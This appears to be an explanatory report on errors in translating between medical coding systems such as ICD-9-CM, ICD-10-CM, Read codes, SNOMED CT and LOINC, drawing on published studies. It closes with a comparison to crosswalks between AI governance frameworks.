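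The National Center for Health Statistics states that "GEMs are not crosswalks". It reserves that word for one-to-one tables that work the same way in both directions. Anyone who needs a single answer has to choose from the options in the GEMs, and the right choice depends on the purpose. When there are only a few patients and their medical records are available, the center recommends looking up the new codes directly instead of using the GEMs.

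### A diagnosis that doesn't come back

Grief, Patel and colleagues, in *Simulation of ICD-9 to ICD-10-CM Transition for Family Medicine*, describe three diabetes codes that show what can happen when someone translates a diagnosis into the other version and back again:

1. A patient's record has the new code E13.9, "other specified" diabetes without complications. This is not the code for type 2 diabetes.
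2. The backward file offers two old codes, 249.00 for secondary diabetes (diabetes with another cause, such as a different disease) and 250.00 for type 2 diabetes. An analyst chooses 250.00.
3. The forward file translates 250.00 into E11.9, type 2 diabetes without complications.

The patient's record now lists type 2 diabetes. An analyst who tested only 250.00 and E11.9 wouldn't have found the problem, because those two codes translate into each other. The problem appears only when a record starts from E13.9. Grief and colleagues warn that a diabetes registry could therefore show more type 2 patients after the change than before, which matters because some payments to doctors depend on such registries.

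Translating an old code into the new system and back can fail too. ICD-9-CM has seven codes for a first tuberculosis infection, which differ in how a laboratory confirmed it, while ICD-10-CM has a single code for primary respiratory tuberculosis. If the old code records that a bacterial culture confirmed the infection, the new code loses that detail, so it can't show which of the seven codes was the original.

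HHS, the US health department, used both GEMs files to reduce such failures when it made an ICD-10 version of a Medicare database. (Medicare is the federal insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over.) If an old code had several possible translations, HHS considered only those that translated back to the same old code, if there were any. This rule makes the conversion more consistent, but it can't establish which new code was right for a particular patient.

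### Five classes of mapping

In *The discriminatory cost of ICD-10-CM transition between clinical specialties* (2013), Boyd and colleagues examined how much of the coding system had problems like these. They combined the forward and backward files into a network, with codes as points and translations as arrows, and sorted the old codes into five classes by the arrows around them.

| Class | Pattern | Example |
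|---|---|---|
| Identity | One old code and one new code translate into each other | Salmonella meningitis (003.21 and A02.21) |
| Class-to-subclass | One old code splits into several new ones | "Other appendectomy" (47.09) splits into three codes for different ways of reaching the appendix |
| Subclass-to-class | Several old codes merge into one new one | Unspecified depressive psychosis (296.20) and depressive disorder not classified elsewhere (311) both become F32.9, a single episode of major depression |
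| No transition | The old code has no new counterpart | Some pregnancy codes |
| Convoluted | Several old and new codes have tangled translations that don't all work in both directions | Type 2 diabetes without complications (250.00), because of E13.9 |

They later applied the same method to the separate codes for procedures such as operations and biopsies. Both their work and the related studies by specialty relied mostly on 2010 data from Medicaid in Illinois. Medicaid is the public insurance program for people with low incomes.

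| What they counted | Convoluted | No transition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICD-9-CM diagnosis codes in the official mappings | 36% | – | Boyd and colleagues, 2013 |
| Costs of 24,008 visits to 217 emergency departments | 27% | – | Boyd and colleagues, 2013 |
| All 3,878 old procedure codes | 55% | 5% | Boyd, Li and colleagues, in *ICD-10 procedure codes produce transition challenges* |
| Procedure codes in Medicaid data on 3,290 patients | 55% | 2% | Boyd and colleagues, procedures |
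| 1,635 diagnosis codes that family doctors used | 27% | 3% | Grief and colleagues |
| Diagnosis codes that internists used | 25% | 2% | Caskey and colleagues |
| 51,078 visits to internists | 22% | 1% | Caskey and colleagues |

These percentages are easy to attach to the wrong total. Kusnoor and colleagues' review gives the 36% as a result for the 24,008 emergency visits and the 5% as one for the 3,290 Medicaid patients, but both percentages describe the official mappings as a whole. Caskey and colleagues say that internists used 3,191 codes, but the counts in their table add up to 2,429, which is the total used for the 25%.

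Among internists, who are doctors for adults, the share of visits with a convoluted code varied by subspecialty. It was more than half for rheumatologists, who treat diseases such as arthritis, and was also high in general medicine and endocrinology, which includes diabetes care. Across all internists, convoluted codes accounted for 30% of payments and a smaller share of visits.

Procedures were harder to map than diagnoses, partly because the number of procedure codes grew about 18-fold, compared with fivefold for diagnosis codes. The old code 45.16 covers examining the esophagus, stomach and upper intestine through a flexible tube and taking a biopsy. It links to 20 new codes, some of which also link to other old codes for biopsies of the same organs. Bills for this common procedure totaled almost $1.5 million in the Illinois data, so a hospital comparing its costs before and after the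 change couldn't dismiss it as rare.

### Which conditions crossed cleanly

Some conditions mapped well because the two versions classify them by the same characteristics. Both identify salmonella meningitis by the organism and the part of the body it infects, and both have a code for acute myeloid leukemia in remission. The National Center for Health Statistics says that many codes for infections, cancers, and eye and ear diseases correspond fairly closely. In Boyd and colleagues' 2013 study, only 5% of mappings for blood diseases were convoluted, compared with 60% each for obstetrics and injuries.

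Obstetrics did badly because the new version organizes it differently. For spotting (light bleeding) during pregnancy, ICD-9-CM codes record whether the patient gave birth during that episode of care, while ICD-10-CM codes record which trimester she was in. An old record coded as "antepartum", meaning before the birth, could belong to any of the three trimesters. More careful mapping wouldn't help, because the old code doesn't include the trimester.

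Injury codes have a similar problem. In ICD-9-CM, a "complicated" open wound could mean one with delayed healing, delayed treatment, an infection or a foreign body. ICD-10-CM has no such general category. Its codes specify the type of wound and whether it contains a foreign body, and coders record any infection separately.

But we can't assume that a whole branch of medicine maps cleanly. Boyd said in 2015 that 40% of codes for infectious and parasitic diseases were complex, though many others in that chapter correspond closely. A patient with an easily mapped blood disease may also have an infection that is much harder to map.

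Extra detail can also distort a comparison over time when the underlying disease hasn't changed. ICD-9-CM had one code for a crisis in a common form of sickle cell disease. Three new codes translate back to it: one for a crisis with acute chest syndrome, one for a crisis in which blood collects in the spleen, and one for an unspecified crisis. If a researcher followed only the code for an unspecified crisis, crises would appear to fall in October 2015. Adding the three together would avoid this but lose the new detail.

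### Convoluted doesn't mean wrong

"Convoluted" means that a mapping is ambiguous, not that it is wrong, so the 36% figure is not an error rate. The mapping from 250.00 to E11.9 is convoluted, but it is correct for a patient with uncomplicated type 2 diabetes.

A mapping can also be badly wrong in a specialty with few convoluted mappings. In Boyd's example from hematology, the code for unspecified primary thrombocytopenia, a shortage of platelets in the blood, originally mapped to essential thrombocythemia, an excess of them. A later version corrected this, but Boyd warned that some insurers and electronic records suppliers might still be using the old mapping.

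The pattern of arrows can't reveal a mistake like that, so several teams asked doctors to check the mappings. Caskey and colleagues had at least two internists review each of 295 mappings, 235 for frequently used convoluted codes and 60 for heavily used codes from the simpler classes.

| Verdict | Mappings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 166 (56%) | – |
| Information loss | 36 (12%) | Angina that occurs when lying down becomes "other forms of angina" |
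| Overlapping categories | 54 (18%) | A code for high blood fats splits into "unspecified" and "other", and doctors can't tell which to use |
| Inconsistent | 39 (13%) | Pain in multiple joints becomes pain in one unspecified joint |

The paper combines the last three verdicts into a total of 43%, but only the 13% labeled "inconsistent" had a clinically different meaning after translation. The 13% isn't an error rate for the whole system, because the researchers deliberately chose difficult and common codes. The internists often disagreed at first, with a kappa of 0.55, then discussed every difference and settled on a verdict.

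Grief and colleagues' results depend even more on how many reviewers must judge a mapping wrong before it counts as wrong. Three family doctors reviewed the mappings for 53 common convoluted codes. Of these, 16 (about 30%) were judged wrong by at least one doctor, 3 (about 6%) by at least two, and none by all three.

HealthDay reports a higher figure for emergency medicine, from a study by Jacob Krive and colleagues. They classified 27% of 1,830 codes as convoluted and found 23% of those mappings clinically incorrect. The incorrect mappings accounted for 8% of visits.

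The family doctors and internists judged whether translated codes made clinical sense, but they didn't check the codes against patients' charts. They could see that "multiple joints" had become "one joint", but they couldn't measure how many patients would end up with a wrong diagnosis if a hospital converted its records automatically.

### Jumps in the statistics

Mainor and colleagues looked for the effects of the change in a complete set of Medicare hospital records from 2012 to 2015. If a diagnosis suddenly became more common in October 2015, the cause could be the new codes, the time of year or a real change in people's health. They tried to separate these in three steps:

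1. For each week, they calculated the share of hospital stays with a given condition on record, then averaged the weeks in each quarter.
2. They compared the last quarter of 2015, the first with the new codes, with the last quarter of 2014. Using the same quarter kept seasonal illnesses from distorting the result.
3. They subtracted the average change between the last quarters of earlier years, so that a condition that was already becoming more common wouldn't look like a coding effect.

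If s is the share of stays in the last quarter of each year, the excess change is:

excess = (s₂₀₁₅ − s₂₀₁₄) − ½ × [(s₂₀₁₃ − s₂₀₁₂) + (s₂₀₁₄ − s₂₀₁₃)]

Suppose a condition appeared in 10% of stays in the last quarter of 2012, 10.5% in the same quarter of 2013, 11% in 2014 and 14.5% in 2015. The latest rise is 3.5 points, but the condition was already rising by half a point a year, so the excess is 3 points.

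Mainor and colleagues found the largest jumps when they used the GEMs to translate the Elixhauser conditions, a list that researchers use to adjust for how ill patients are. The excess change ranged from −8.9% for cardiac arrhythmias (irregular heartbeats) to +10.9% for psychoses. These figures are differences between two shares, so they are probably percentage points, though the paper usually writes "percent". Researchers who used these definitions to study death rates could mistake the change in coding for a change in how ill hospital patients were.

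The paper doesn't explain the jump in psychoses, but one possible cause is the merging of depression codes seen in Grief and colleagues' study. If a definition of psychosis included the old code for depressive psychosis, the GEMs would translate it into F32.9, which also covers the much more common depressive disorder. Boyd and colleagues class this mapping as simple, but it could produce a large error. In the family medicine data, doctors had used the psychosis code 17 times and the other depression code 239 times. Translating both would put 256 visits under F32.9, about 15 times as many as the psychosis code had before. Whether this happened in the Medicare analysis depends on which codes its definition included.

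Other definitions produced smaller jumps. Medicare's research database has old and new definitions for 27 common chronic conditions. With these, the largest rise from the last quarter of 2014 to the last quarter of 2015 was 3.2%, for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and the largest fall was 1.8%, for depression. The figure for heart attacks stayed stable. Canadian researchers had combined software with clinicians' judgment to align another set of definitions, but in the Medicare data these still produced a rise of 8.5 percentage points in dementia.

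Asthma jumped by 20% under the Medicare database's August 2017 definition, a rare case in which the team could find and fix the cause. Clinicians found three codes in the definition that fitted COPD better than asthma, and the jump disappeared when they removed them. The database's managers removed the same codes in November.

A shift that begins in the same week as a new coding system is unlikely to reflect a change in patients' health, especially for a chronic condition. But Mainor and colleagues acknowledge that timing alone doesn't prove the cause, and they had only three months of data under the new system. Coders were still learning it and may have made mistakes unrelated to the mappings. Medicare also said that for the first year it wouldn't reject claims just because their codes weren't specific enough, so doctors had less reason to choose the most precise ones.

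Other studies found less disruption. Kusnoor and colleagues describe a comparison of 34 chronic conditions among a million patients in the Veterans Affairs health system that found most diagnoses were consistent across the change. Exceptions included higher recorded rates of Alzheimer's disease and lower rates of arthritis. Another study, of older adults with serious illness, found no significant differences in costs, use of care or deaths between the group identified with the old codes and the group identified with the new ones.

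The United States had adopted ICD-10 for causes of death earlier, in 1999, and researchers tested the effect of that change more directly by comparing the leading causes of about 1.85 million deaths from 1996 under each version. The top five stayed the same, but diabetes changed places with influenza and pneumonia, and Alzheimer's disease entered the top ten in eighth place. Because both rankings used the same deaths, a change in people's health couldn't explain the difference.

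## Mapping clinical records through SNOMED CT

Researchers who combine records from many countries must translate between dozens of unrelated code systems, whereas hospitals that moved from ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM only had to translate between two versions of one classification. Linking every pair of 80 systems would take 3,160 mappings, but linking each system to one shared vocabulary takes only 80. *Effect of vocabulary mapping for conditions on phenotype cohorts* (Hripcsak, Levine and colleagues, 2018) describes how Observational Health Data Sciences and Informatics (OHDSI), an international research network, maintains mappings from 80 source vocabularies to a smaller set of standard ones, with SNOMED CT as the standard for diagnoses.

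SNOMED CT suits this role because it is more detailed than ICD and can place one concept under several headings. *Adaptation and validation of a coding algorithm for the Charlson Comorbidity Index* (Fortin, Reps and Ryan, 2022) gives the example of kidney disease in pregnancy, which ICD lists only under pregnancy but SNOMED CT lists under both pregnancy and kidney disease. However, translating a diagnosis from one system to another through SNOMED CT requires two mappings, and either can fail.

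### Family doctors' records in the UK Biobank

UK Biobank is a research database on half a million British volunteers. Its hospital records mostly use ICD-10, while its family doctors' records use Read codes, an older British system that SNOMED CT is replacing. In *Mapping of UK Biobank clinical codes*, Stroganov, Fedarovich and colleagues (2022) tested ways of translating the Read codes so that researchers could use both sets of records together. Two curators independently mapped a random sample of 1,313 disease codes by hand, and the team then resolved the curators' disagreements.

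The curators found an exact counterpart in ICD-10-CM for only 796 codes (60.6%, 95% confidence interval 58.0% to 63.2%). For another 413, they had to use a broader code. For example, they mapped jet lag to "other sleep disorders".

The team then compared several automatic methods with the curators' choices. An automatic translation could count as correct even if the curators' own code was broader than the original, so the error rates below don't include the detail that any mapper would have lost.

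| Route from Read codes to ICD-10 | Share that failed | What counts as failure | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, using every translation in the official tables | 31% | Imprecise or incorrect | 28.0–33.4% |
| Direct, using only translations flagged as reliable | 21% | Imprecise | 19.0–24.1% |
| Through SNOMED CT, with curators choosing the SNOMED CT code | 48.2% | Imprecise or missing | 45.5–50.9% |
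| Through SNOMED CT, fully automatic | 65.9% | Imprecise or missing | 62.6–69.2% |

The percentages in the rows don't all cover the same codes. The 31% seems to leave out 60 codes whose translation was missing, was wrong, or belonged in a separate vocabulary for tumors, and including them gives 35%. The 21% leaves out many more codes, because a quarter of them had no translation flagged as reliable. If those count as failures too, the rate is about 41%. Going through SNOMED CT was still worse than either direct method.

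The automatic chain produced no ICD-10 code for 43.4% of terms, which explains much of the 65.9%. Among the terms that did get a code, about 40% of the translations were imprecise, so supplying the missing codes wouldn't have made the chain better than the direct route unless the new translations were unusually good.

Many of the gaps may come from changes in SNOMED CT. For 42% of the Read codes the team could check, SNOMED CT's own mapping led to an inactive concept. An inactive concept may well have no ICD-10 code. Stroganov and colleagues don't make this connection, but the two percentages are close.

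The curators' work may also not explain all of the difference between 48.2% and 65.9%. SNOMED CT contains only version 3 of the Read codes, so the automatic chain couldn't map the 523 codes in the sample that came from version 2. The widths of the confidence intervals are consistent with the automatic figure being based on the remaining 790 codes and the other figure on all 1,313.

Most of the team worked for Rancho BioSciences, which makes the matching software that suggested codes to the curators, so the firm has an interest in their conclusion that combining automatic and manual curation works best. One example that doesn't depend on the software also fits that conclusion. Hospital records showed 28 patients with disorders of aromatic amino-acid metabolism, a group of rare conditions, while the automatically translated family doctors' records showed 21,173. The official tables listed several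 ICD-10 codes for osteoarthritis, one of them for a metabolic disorder, and the automatic method applied them all. After the team removed the wrong translations, 51 patients remained. Two incorrect rows among tens of thousands caused most of the error because osteoarthritis is so common.

### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose each of two mappings gives the right code for 90% of terms. If their errors are independent, the chained mapping is right for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of terms, and a third link of the same quality would lower this to about 73%. The general rule for two links is:

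P(chain right) = P(first link right) × P(second link right, given that the first was right)

This ignores the rare cases in which a second error happens to undo the first.

Errors in the two mappings are often correlated. The chain stays at 90% if both mappings fail on the same 10% of terms, but falls to 80% if they fail on entirely different ones. Vaguely worded terms are hard to map into any system, which should move real chains toward 90%.

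In the UK Biobank results, when curators chose the SNOMED CT code, the chain gave the right ICD-10 code 51.8% of the time, which mainly reflects the quality of the second link. The automatic first link produced the same SNOMED CT code as the curators 54% of the time. If the errors were independent, the automatic chain would have been right for about 28% of terms (0.54 × 0.518), but it was right for 34.1%. This may be because ICD-10 is less detailed, so two different SNOMED CT codes can lead to the same ICD-10 code. The samples differ, so this comparison is only approximate.

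A chain of mappings can also give a wrong result even when every link is correct. ICD-10-CM has a single code for cancers of the ribs, sternum and collarbone. A mapper can correctly record that "cancer of the rib" is narrower than this code, and that the code is broader than "cancer of the collarbone". If somebody joins the two rows and ignores the relations, rib cancer is mapped to collarbone cancer. Two exact matches combine into an exact match, and if A is narrower than B and B is narrower than C, A is narrower than C. But if A is narrower than B and B is broader than C, those relations don't establish how A relates to C.

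Software can apply these rules only if the relations are right. In a table of broad and narrow SNOMED CT matches for the same Read code, Stroganov and colleagues list "tardive dyskinesia" as the broad match for one movement disorder and "disorder of nervous system" as the narrow one. These labels seem to be reversed.

Mappings also go out of date. OHDSI keeps a library of definitions for selecting patients with particular conditions. Dymshyts (2024) checked 599 of these against later releases of the vocabularies and found that 343 (57%) had changed. The updates added 2,665 source codes to the definitions and removed 854. A researcher could therefore run the same definition twice, a year apart, and select different patients from the same records.

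### How often coders agree

The UK Biobank team treated its curators' final choices as the right answers. Other studies have examined how often experts coding the same material in SNOMED CT choose the same codes.

In *Qualitative analysis of manual annotations of clinical text with SNOMED CT*, Miñarro-Giménez, Martínez-Costa and colleagues (2018) gave 20 short extracts from medical documents to two annotators, recruited from physicians and final-year medical students. Two coding experts then reviewed the annotations and wrote a reference version, which divided the text into 231 passages. The paper also summarizes earlier studies. Andrews, Richesson and Krischer (2007) compared three professional coding companies. Chiang and colleagues (2006) compared three physicians using two programs for searching SNOMED CT, and Hwang and colleagues compared three physicians coding eye cases.

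For *Exploring the consistency, quality and challenges in manual and automated coding* (2025), Del-Pinto, Demetriou and colleagues asked two rheumatologists to code lines from the diagnosis lists in hospital letters.

| Study | Coders | How often they chose the same codes |
|---|---|---|
| Andrews and colleagues | Three coding companies | 33% |
| Chiang and colleagues | Three physicians | 44% with one search program, 53% with the other |
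| Hwang and colleagues | Three physicians | 44% |
| Miñarro-Giménez and colleagues | Two annotators | 29% |
| Del-Pinto and colleagues | Two rheumatologists | 73% |

The rheumatologists had an easier task than the annotators. They coded only diagnoses, from short lines in letters from a rheumatology department. The annotators also coded drugs, procedures and body parts, in extracts from many branches of medicine. Agreement between the rheumatologists was 82% for lines with one diagnosis but only 8% for lines with several.

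Some disagreements are harmless, as when one of Miñarro-Giménez and colleagues' annotators coded "former smoker" as "ex-smoker" and the other combined "smoker" with "in the past". Others would matter a great deal to a patient. In one extract, "MVT qd" meant three cancer drugs given daily, but an annotator coded it as a daily multivitamin. The researchers attributed most disagreements to human causes such as carelessness, gaps in medical knowledge and failed searches. These contributed to 156 disagreements, compared with 38 for gaps in the instructions and 22 for the structure of SNOMED CT. The researchers didn't interview the annotators, so these causes are partly guesses.

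In the same study, the two annotators chose the same codes for 67 passages, but the experts preferred different codes for 17 of them. If the experts were right, the annotators were wrong in about a quarter of the cases where they agreed.

Shared tools can help medical coders agree. In *Web-Based Information Infrastructure Increases the Interrater Reliability of Medical Coders* (Varghese, Sandmann and Dugas, 2018), six medical experts coded 602 items from clinical trials and agreed more when a website suggested codes.

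### Agreement beyond chance

*Mapping the categories of the Swedish primary health care version of ICD-10* shows how much lower kappa can be than raw agreement. In this trial, two coders matched 972 ICD-10 categories to SNOMED CT concepts and rated each match as completely or partly concordant. Their ratings agreed 89% of the time.

The table shows how often the coders' ratings would have agreed if each coder had used each rating as often as before but assigned the ratings to matches at random. It leaves out the few categories for which a coder found no concept.

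| Rating | Coder 1 | Coder 2 | Both choose it by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completely concordant | 86.7% | 88.2% | 0.867 × 0.882 = 76.5% |
| Partly concordant | 13.3% | 11.8% | 0.133 × 0.118 = 1.6% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 78.1% |

The coders' agreement was 89.0%, which is 10.9 points above the 78.1% expected by chance. The largest possible improvement over chance was 21.9 points, so kappa is 10.9 / 21.9, or about 0.50. The published figure is 0.49, which the researchers call moderate.

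The low kappa matters because the coders were trying to identify the imperfect matches. Both rated the great majority as complete, so they could agree on most of the list while often disagreeing about which matches were partial. In the Swedish trial, most partial matches were rated that way because the SNOMED CT concept was more specific than the ICD-10 category (77 of the first coder's 127 partial matches and 75 of the second coder's 114).

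### Laboratory tests

Hospitals label laboratory tests with codes from LOINC (Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes), the dominant international system. Each LOINC code specifies six attributes, including the substance measured, the type of sample and the method of observation, so glucose in blood and glucose in urine have different codes. *Harmonizing Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC) Codes and Units* explains that a hospital's system rarely has all this information in one place, so someone assigning a code may see only the word "glucose" and have to look for the sample type elsewhere.

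Audits have nevertheless found fairly low error rates. Lin, Vreeman and colleagues (2010) reviewed 884 mapped tests by hand. Only 4 had a completely unrelated LOINC code, and 36 (about 4%) had a mistake in at least one of the six attributes. Causes included human error, mapping at the wrong level of detail, and not knowing what a test meant or how LOINC names tests.

In *Mis-mappings between a producer's quantitative test codes and LOINC codes*, McDonald, Baik and colleagues (2022) used software and manual review to check a much larger set, about 179.5 million results from 3,029 tests. They found that 95.4% of the results had the correct code, which leaves more than 8 million that did not.

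A third study, *Encoding laboratory testing data*, compared the LOINC codes that five medical centers used with the ones that the tests' manufacturers recommended. The codes differed for 136 of 331 tests (41%), and the rate varied significantly from center to center. This is a rate of disagreement, not error. A mismatch could mean that the center was wrong, that the manufacturer was wrong, or that the center chose a code with a different level of detail. In the other two audits, whose results look far better, reviewers decided whether a code was right, which is much closer to what a patient or researcher needs to know.

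### The Charlson index

Fortin and colleagues tested whether mapping errors affect the Charlson Comorbidity Index, a score that combines 17 conditions, such as dementia and kidney disease, to predict whether a hospital patient will die within a year. A widely used version, by Quan and colleagues, identifies the conditions with lists of ICD codes. Fortin and colleagues built a SNOMED CT version in three steps:

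1. They translated Quan's ICD lists into SNOMED CT.
2. They translated the result back into ICD and compared it with the original lists.
3. Clinical experts reviewed every SNOMED CT code that had caused a difference, and decided whether to keep it.

Of the 5,343 ICD codes that appeared in either version, 4,648 (87%) still matched after this review. The other 695 differed for several reasons.

| Cause of the difference | ICD codes | Effect |
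|---|---|---|
| One SNOMED CT code covers several ICD codes, including relevant ones missing from Quan's list | 138 | Useful gain |
| One SNOMED CT code covers several ICD codes, including irrelevant ones | 422 | Noise |
| Obsolete ICD code with no SNOMED CT counterpart | 123 | None, since no patient had one |
| SNOMED CT mapping not specific enough | 12 | Codes that the new version couldn't handle properly |

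The useful additions included codes for migraine with a stroke, which Quan's list for diseases of the brain's blood vessels had left out. The noise included codes for diabetes caused by drugs or chemicals. SNOMED CT has one code for kidney disease due to diabetes, so a list that used this code to cover other kinds of diabetes also picked up the drug-induced kind.

The noise was about three times the useful gain, but it barely affected the score. Fortin and colleagues compared the two versions on 1.1 million patients admitted to hospital in 2013 and 1.6 million admitted in 2018, using two American insurance databases. In the 2013 Medicaid data, the average score was 3.75 with the SNOMED CT version and 3.60 with Quan's. The two versions predicted death within a year almost equally well. The c-statistic, which is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who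 survived, was 0.725 with SNOMED CT and 0.723 with Quan's lists. The difference in c-statistic was no larger in the other three comparisons.

The mapping made more difference to some of the individual conditions. In the 2013 Medicaid data, the number of patients with dementia rose 37%, from 26,351 to 36,021. In the other database it rose 40%. Fortin and colleagues don't count these differences as significant, because they compare each difference with how much patients vary and ignore results up to 0.10 on that scale. Their formula also seems to give results about 30% smaller than the usual one. The usual formula gives 0.10 for dementia in the Medicaid data, which is right at their limit.

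The higher dementia count may be a correction, because only four additional ICD-9-CM codes caused the rise and the experts considered all of them relevant. The 23% increase in diabetes with chronic complications in the same data is more suspicious, because 181 of the 211 codes added by the way SNOMED CT groups diagnoses were noise. A hospital could use either version to predict deaths, but a researcher counting cases of dementia or diabetes would get different totals depending on the version.

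The experts' review seems to have been important. OHDSI already had a SNOMED CT version of the index, which its members had used in several major studies without publishing a validation of it. Earlier work that Fortin and colleagues cite found much larger discrepancies between that version and Quan's. For several conditions, more than 5% of patients had the condition according to one version but not the other.

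### Nine groups of patients

Hripcsak and colleagues studied the effect on research more directly. They took nine published definitions for selecting patients with conditions such as appendicitis, cataract and type 2 diabetes, each based mainly on a list of ICD-9-CM codes. They translated the lists into SNOMED CT, used the translations to search a New York hospital database of more than 5 million patients, and counted the patients that each translated list wrongly included or missed.

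They tried making lists by hand and automatically. One automatic method took only the SNOMED CT concepts that the official mapping gave, and another added every narrower concept beneath them. The table shows the number of errors for five of the definitions in records that used both ICD-9-CM and ICD-10-CM.

| Condition | Patients who belong | Errors, list made by hand | Errors, automatic, mapped concepts only | Errors, automatic, with all narrower concepts |
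|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crohn's disease | 4,679 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Type 2 diabetes | 126,828 | 33 | 1,520 | 1,317 |
| Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder | 14,547 | 19 | 1,378 | 1,359 |
| Cataract | 50,953 | 41 | 65 | 2,451 |
| Rheumatoid arthritis | 9,793 | 25 | 25 | 25,151 |

The highest error rate for the lists made by hand was 0.26%, for rheumatoid arthritis, and four of the nine conditions had no errors. Hripcsak and colleagues compare this with an earlier estimate that 14% of diagnosis codes in patients' records are wrong before any mapping. By that comparison, errors in the original records are a much bigger problem for researchers than errors introduced by careful mapping.

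The automatic lists were less predictable, and neither adding narrower concepts nor leaving them out was best for every condition. Adding all the narrower concepts brought in 25,151 people who didn't belong in the rheumatoid arthritis group, more than two and a half times the number who did. One of the original ICD codes covers "other inflammatory polyarthropathies" as well as rheumatoid arthritis, which probably led the software to a very broad concept. But leaving out narrower concepts can miss patients, because ICD-10-CM is more detailed than ICD-9-CM.

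All the errors in the lists made by hand came from several ICD codes sharing one SNOMED CT code. The definition of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder includes ICD-9-CM code 314.0 but excludes the more specific 314.00. Both become "child attention deficit disorder" in SNOMED CT, so no SNOMED CT list can include one and exclude the other. The researchers left the concept out because insurers pay for 314.00 and not for 314.0, so they expected far more patients to have the excluded code. The software kept the concept and added 1,359 people to the group.

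Before the study, Hripcsak and colleagues suggested two reasons why imperfect mappings might do little harm. Common codes may match better than rare ones, and a patient with a chronic illness usually has several related codes on record. If one fails to translate, another can still put the patient in the right group.

There are some reasons for caution. The researchers prepared the handmade lists together with one of the two sets of correct answers, which could have made the results look better than they were. However, the lists did equally well against the original ICD-9-CM definitions, with errors below 0.15%. The sample was also small, at nine conditions, and several of the researchers belong to OHDSI, which maintains the mappings. Each list took between an hour and two days to make, so making lists this carefully for thousands of conditions would take a long time.

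*Translating and evaluating historic phenotyping algorithms using SNOMED CT* covers many more conditions. It tests whether a single SNOMED CT concept, along with everything beneath it, can replace the Read code list for each of 276 diseases. The researchers found a suitable concept for 257, but only 29 of these selected exactly the same patients as the original list. The F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect list and falls when a list includes the wrong patients or misses the right ones, was above 0.9 for 135 (52.5%). For the rest, the single concept selected a noticeably different group. No single concept fits categories labeled "other", such as "other hemolytic anemia", which also caused trouble in the change to ICD-10-CM.

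### Coding by software

Careful mapping takes time, so hospitals would like software to do more of it. Del-Pinto and colleagues compared their two rheumatologists with Concept Tagger, a commercial program that assigns SNOMED CT codes to free text. A panel of clinicians agreed on the right codes for 102 diagnosis lines.

| | Rheumatologists (average) | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the panel's codes, all lines | 78% | 62% |
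| Exactly the panel's codes, lines with one diagnosis | 88% | 77% |
| Exactly the panel's codes, lines with several diagnoses | 21% | 0% |
| Good or acceptable in the panel's judgment | 98% | 88% |

The comparison probably favored the rheumatologists, since both sat on the panel and its members could see the rheumatologists' codes. Twelve percent of the software's codes were unusable, compared with 2% of the rheumatologists'. In a note about a patient's coronary arteries, the software took the abbreviation "RAD" to mean reactive airway disease and added a lung condition. The software was occasionally better than a person. One rheumatologist coded "mild colitis" as a disorder of the colon, which the panel considered too vague, while the software chose "colitis".

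Concept Tagger is a specialized program, so its error rate can't be used to estimate that of today's general-purpose language models. Gottlieb-Smith, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Education Research*, built a crosswalk from ICD-10 to the topics in the child neurology certification exam to check whether trainees were seeing the right range of patients. They tried using an AI platform to expand the exam's list of terms, but found the results neither comprehensive nor reliable and did it by hand. They don't name the platform or give an error rate, so this is weak evidence about AI in general.

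Their account is more useful for showing how teams judge a crosswalk. They first aimed to cover 95% of the diagnosis categories in trainees' cases, but an early version covered fewer than 70% for outpatients. After reviewing the gaps, they added some categories and lowered the target to 90% for outpatients and 70% for inpatients. The final version reached 90.0% and 73.8%. They had good reasons for the change, because many of the unmatched diagnoses, such as immunodeficiency, weren't mainly neurological. But a reader who saw only that the crosswalk had met its targets wouldn't know that the team had lowered them.

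Teams also choose which mappings to check. In *Processing of Electronic Medical Records for Health Services Research*, Rahman, Wang and colleagues (2018) converted a Singapore hospital's records from the Australian version of ICD-10 to ICD-9-CM and mapped 87.1% of them. When a code had no direct translation, their software shortened it or added zeros until it found one. Two physicians reviewed a sample of these altered codes and judged more than 90% of the translations valid. The team did not review the translations in the official table because it considered the table well established, but in the UK Biobank, an official table mapped osteoarthritis to a metabolic disorder.

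## Which medical mapping errors to expect between AI frameworks

Researchers have documented seven kinds of failure in medical mappings, and most of them have a close parallel between AI frameworks.

| Kind of failure | In medicine | Between AI frameworks | Parallel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in detail | Jet lag becomes "other sleep disorders" | OpenAI has two cyber levels where Google DeepMind has one | Yes |
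| Match valid in one direction only | "Other specified" diabetes comes back as type 2 | Adversarial testing counts as red teaming under NIST's profile, but not the reverse | Yes |
| No counterpart | ICD-9-CM had no code for taking too little of an antidepressant | Neither DeepMind nor Anthropic has a level like OpenAI's Critical for cyber attacks | Yes |
| Chaining | Going from Read codes to ICD-10 through SNOMED CT failed more often than going directly | – | None found |
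| Version change | Vocabulary updates altered 57% of OHDSI's patient definitions | Anthropic's policy dropped its cyber category in version 3.0 | Yes |
| Disagreement between coders | Two annotators chose the same SNOMED CT codes 29% of the time | California ruled out a report on the Hugging Face incident, while Arnold and Llerena found one clause unclear | Partly, since they were classifying an event, not mapping terms |
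| Dependence on purpose | A translated Charlson index predicted deaths well but counted 37% more dementia patients | Microsoft's list of clause numbers helps readers find passages but can't show that a company complies | Yes |

No published AI crosswalk appears to join two others, but readers may be tempted to join tables from NIST's collection because each has the AI RMF or its profile on one side. To compare ISO/IEC 42001 with Japan's guidelines, for example, they could use one table to match a clause to part of the AI RMF and another to match that part to the guidelines. But Microsoft's table doesn't record how the items in each pair relate, so they couldn't tell from the tables whether the resulting match was valid.

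### Why the percentages don't carry over

In the UK Biobank study, 31% of direct translations into ICD-10 failed, but the error rate in an AI crosswalk may be different. Stroganov and colleagues drew their sample from about 45,000 disease codes, while AI frameworks have far fewer terms. The main definitions section of SB 53, in the copy kept by AGORA, has 12. In a crosswalk with 12 rows, one wrong row would make the error rate 8%, and two would make it 17%.

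Medical researchers can also weight an error by the number of patients it affects, as with the two bad rows for osteoarthritis. Weighting the rows of an AI crosswalk this way requires a large file of incidents.

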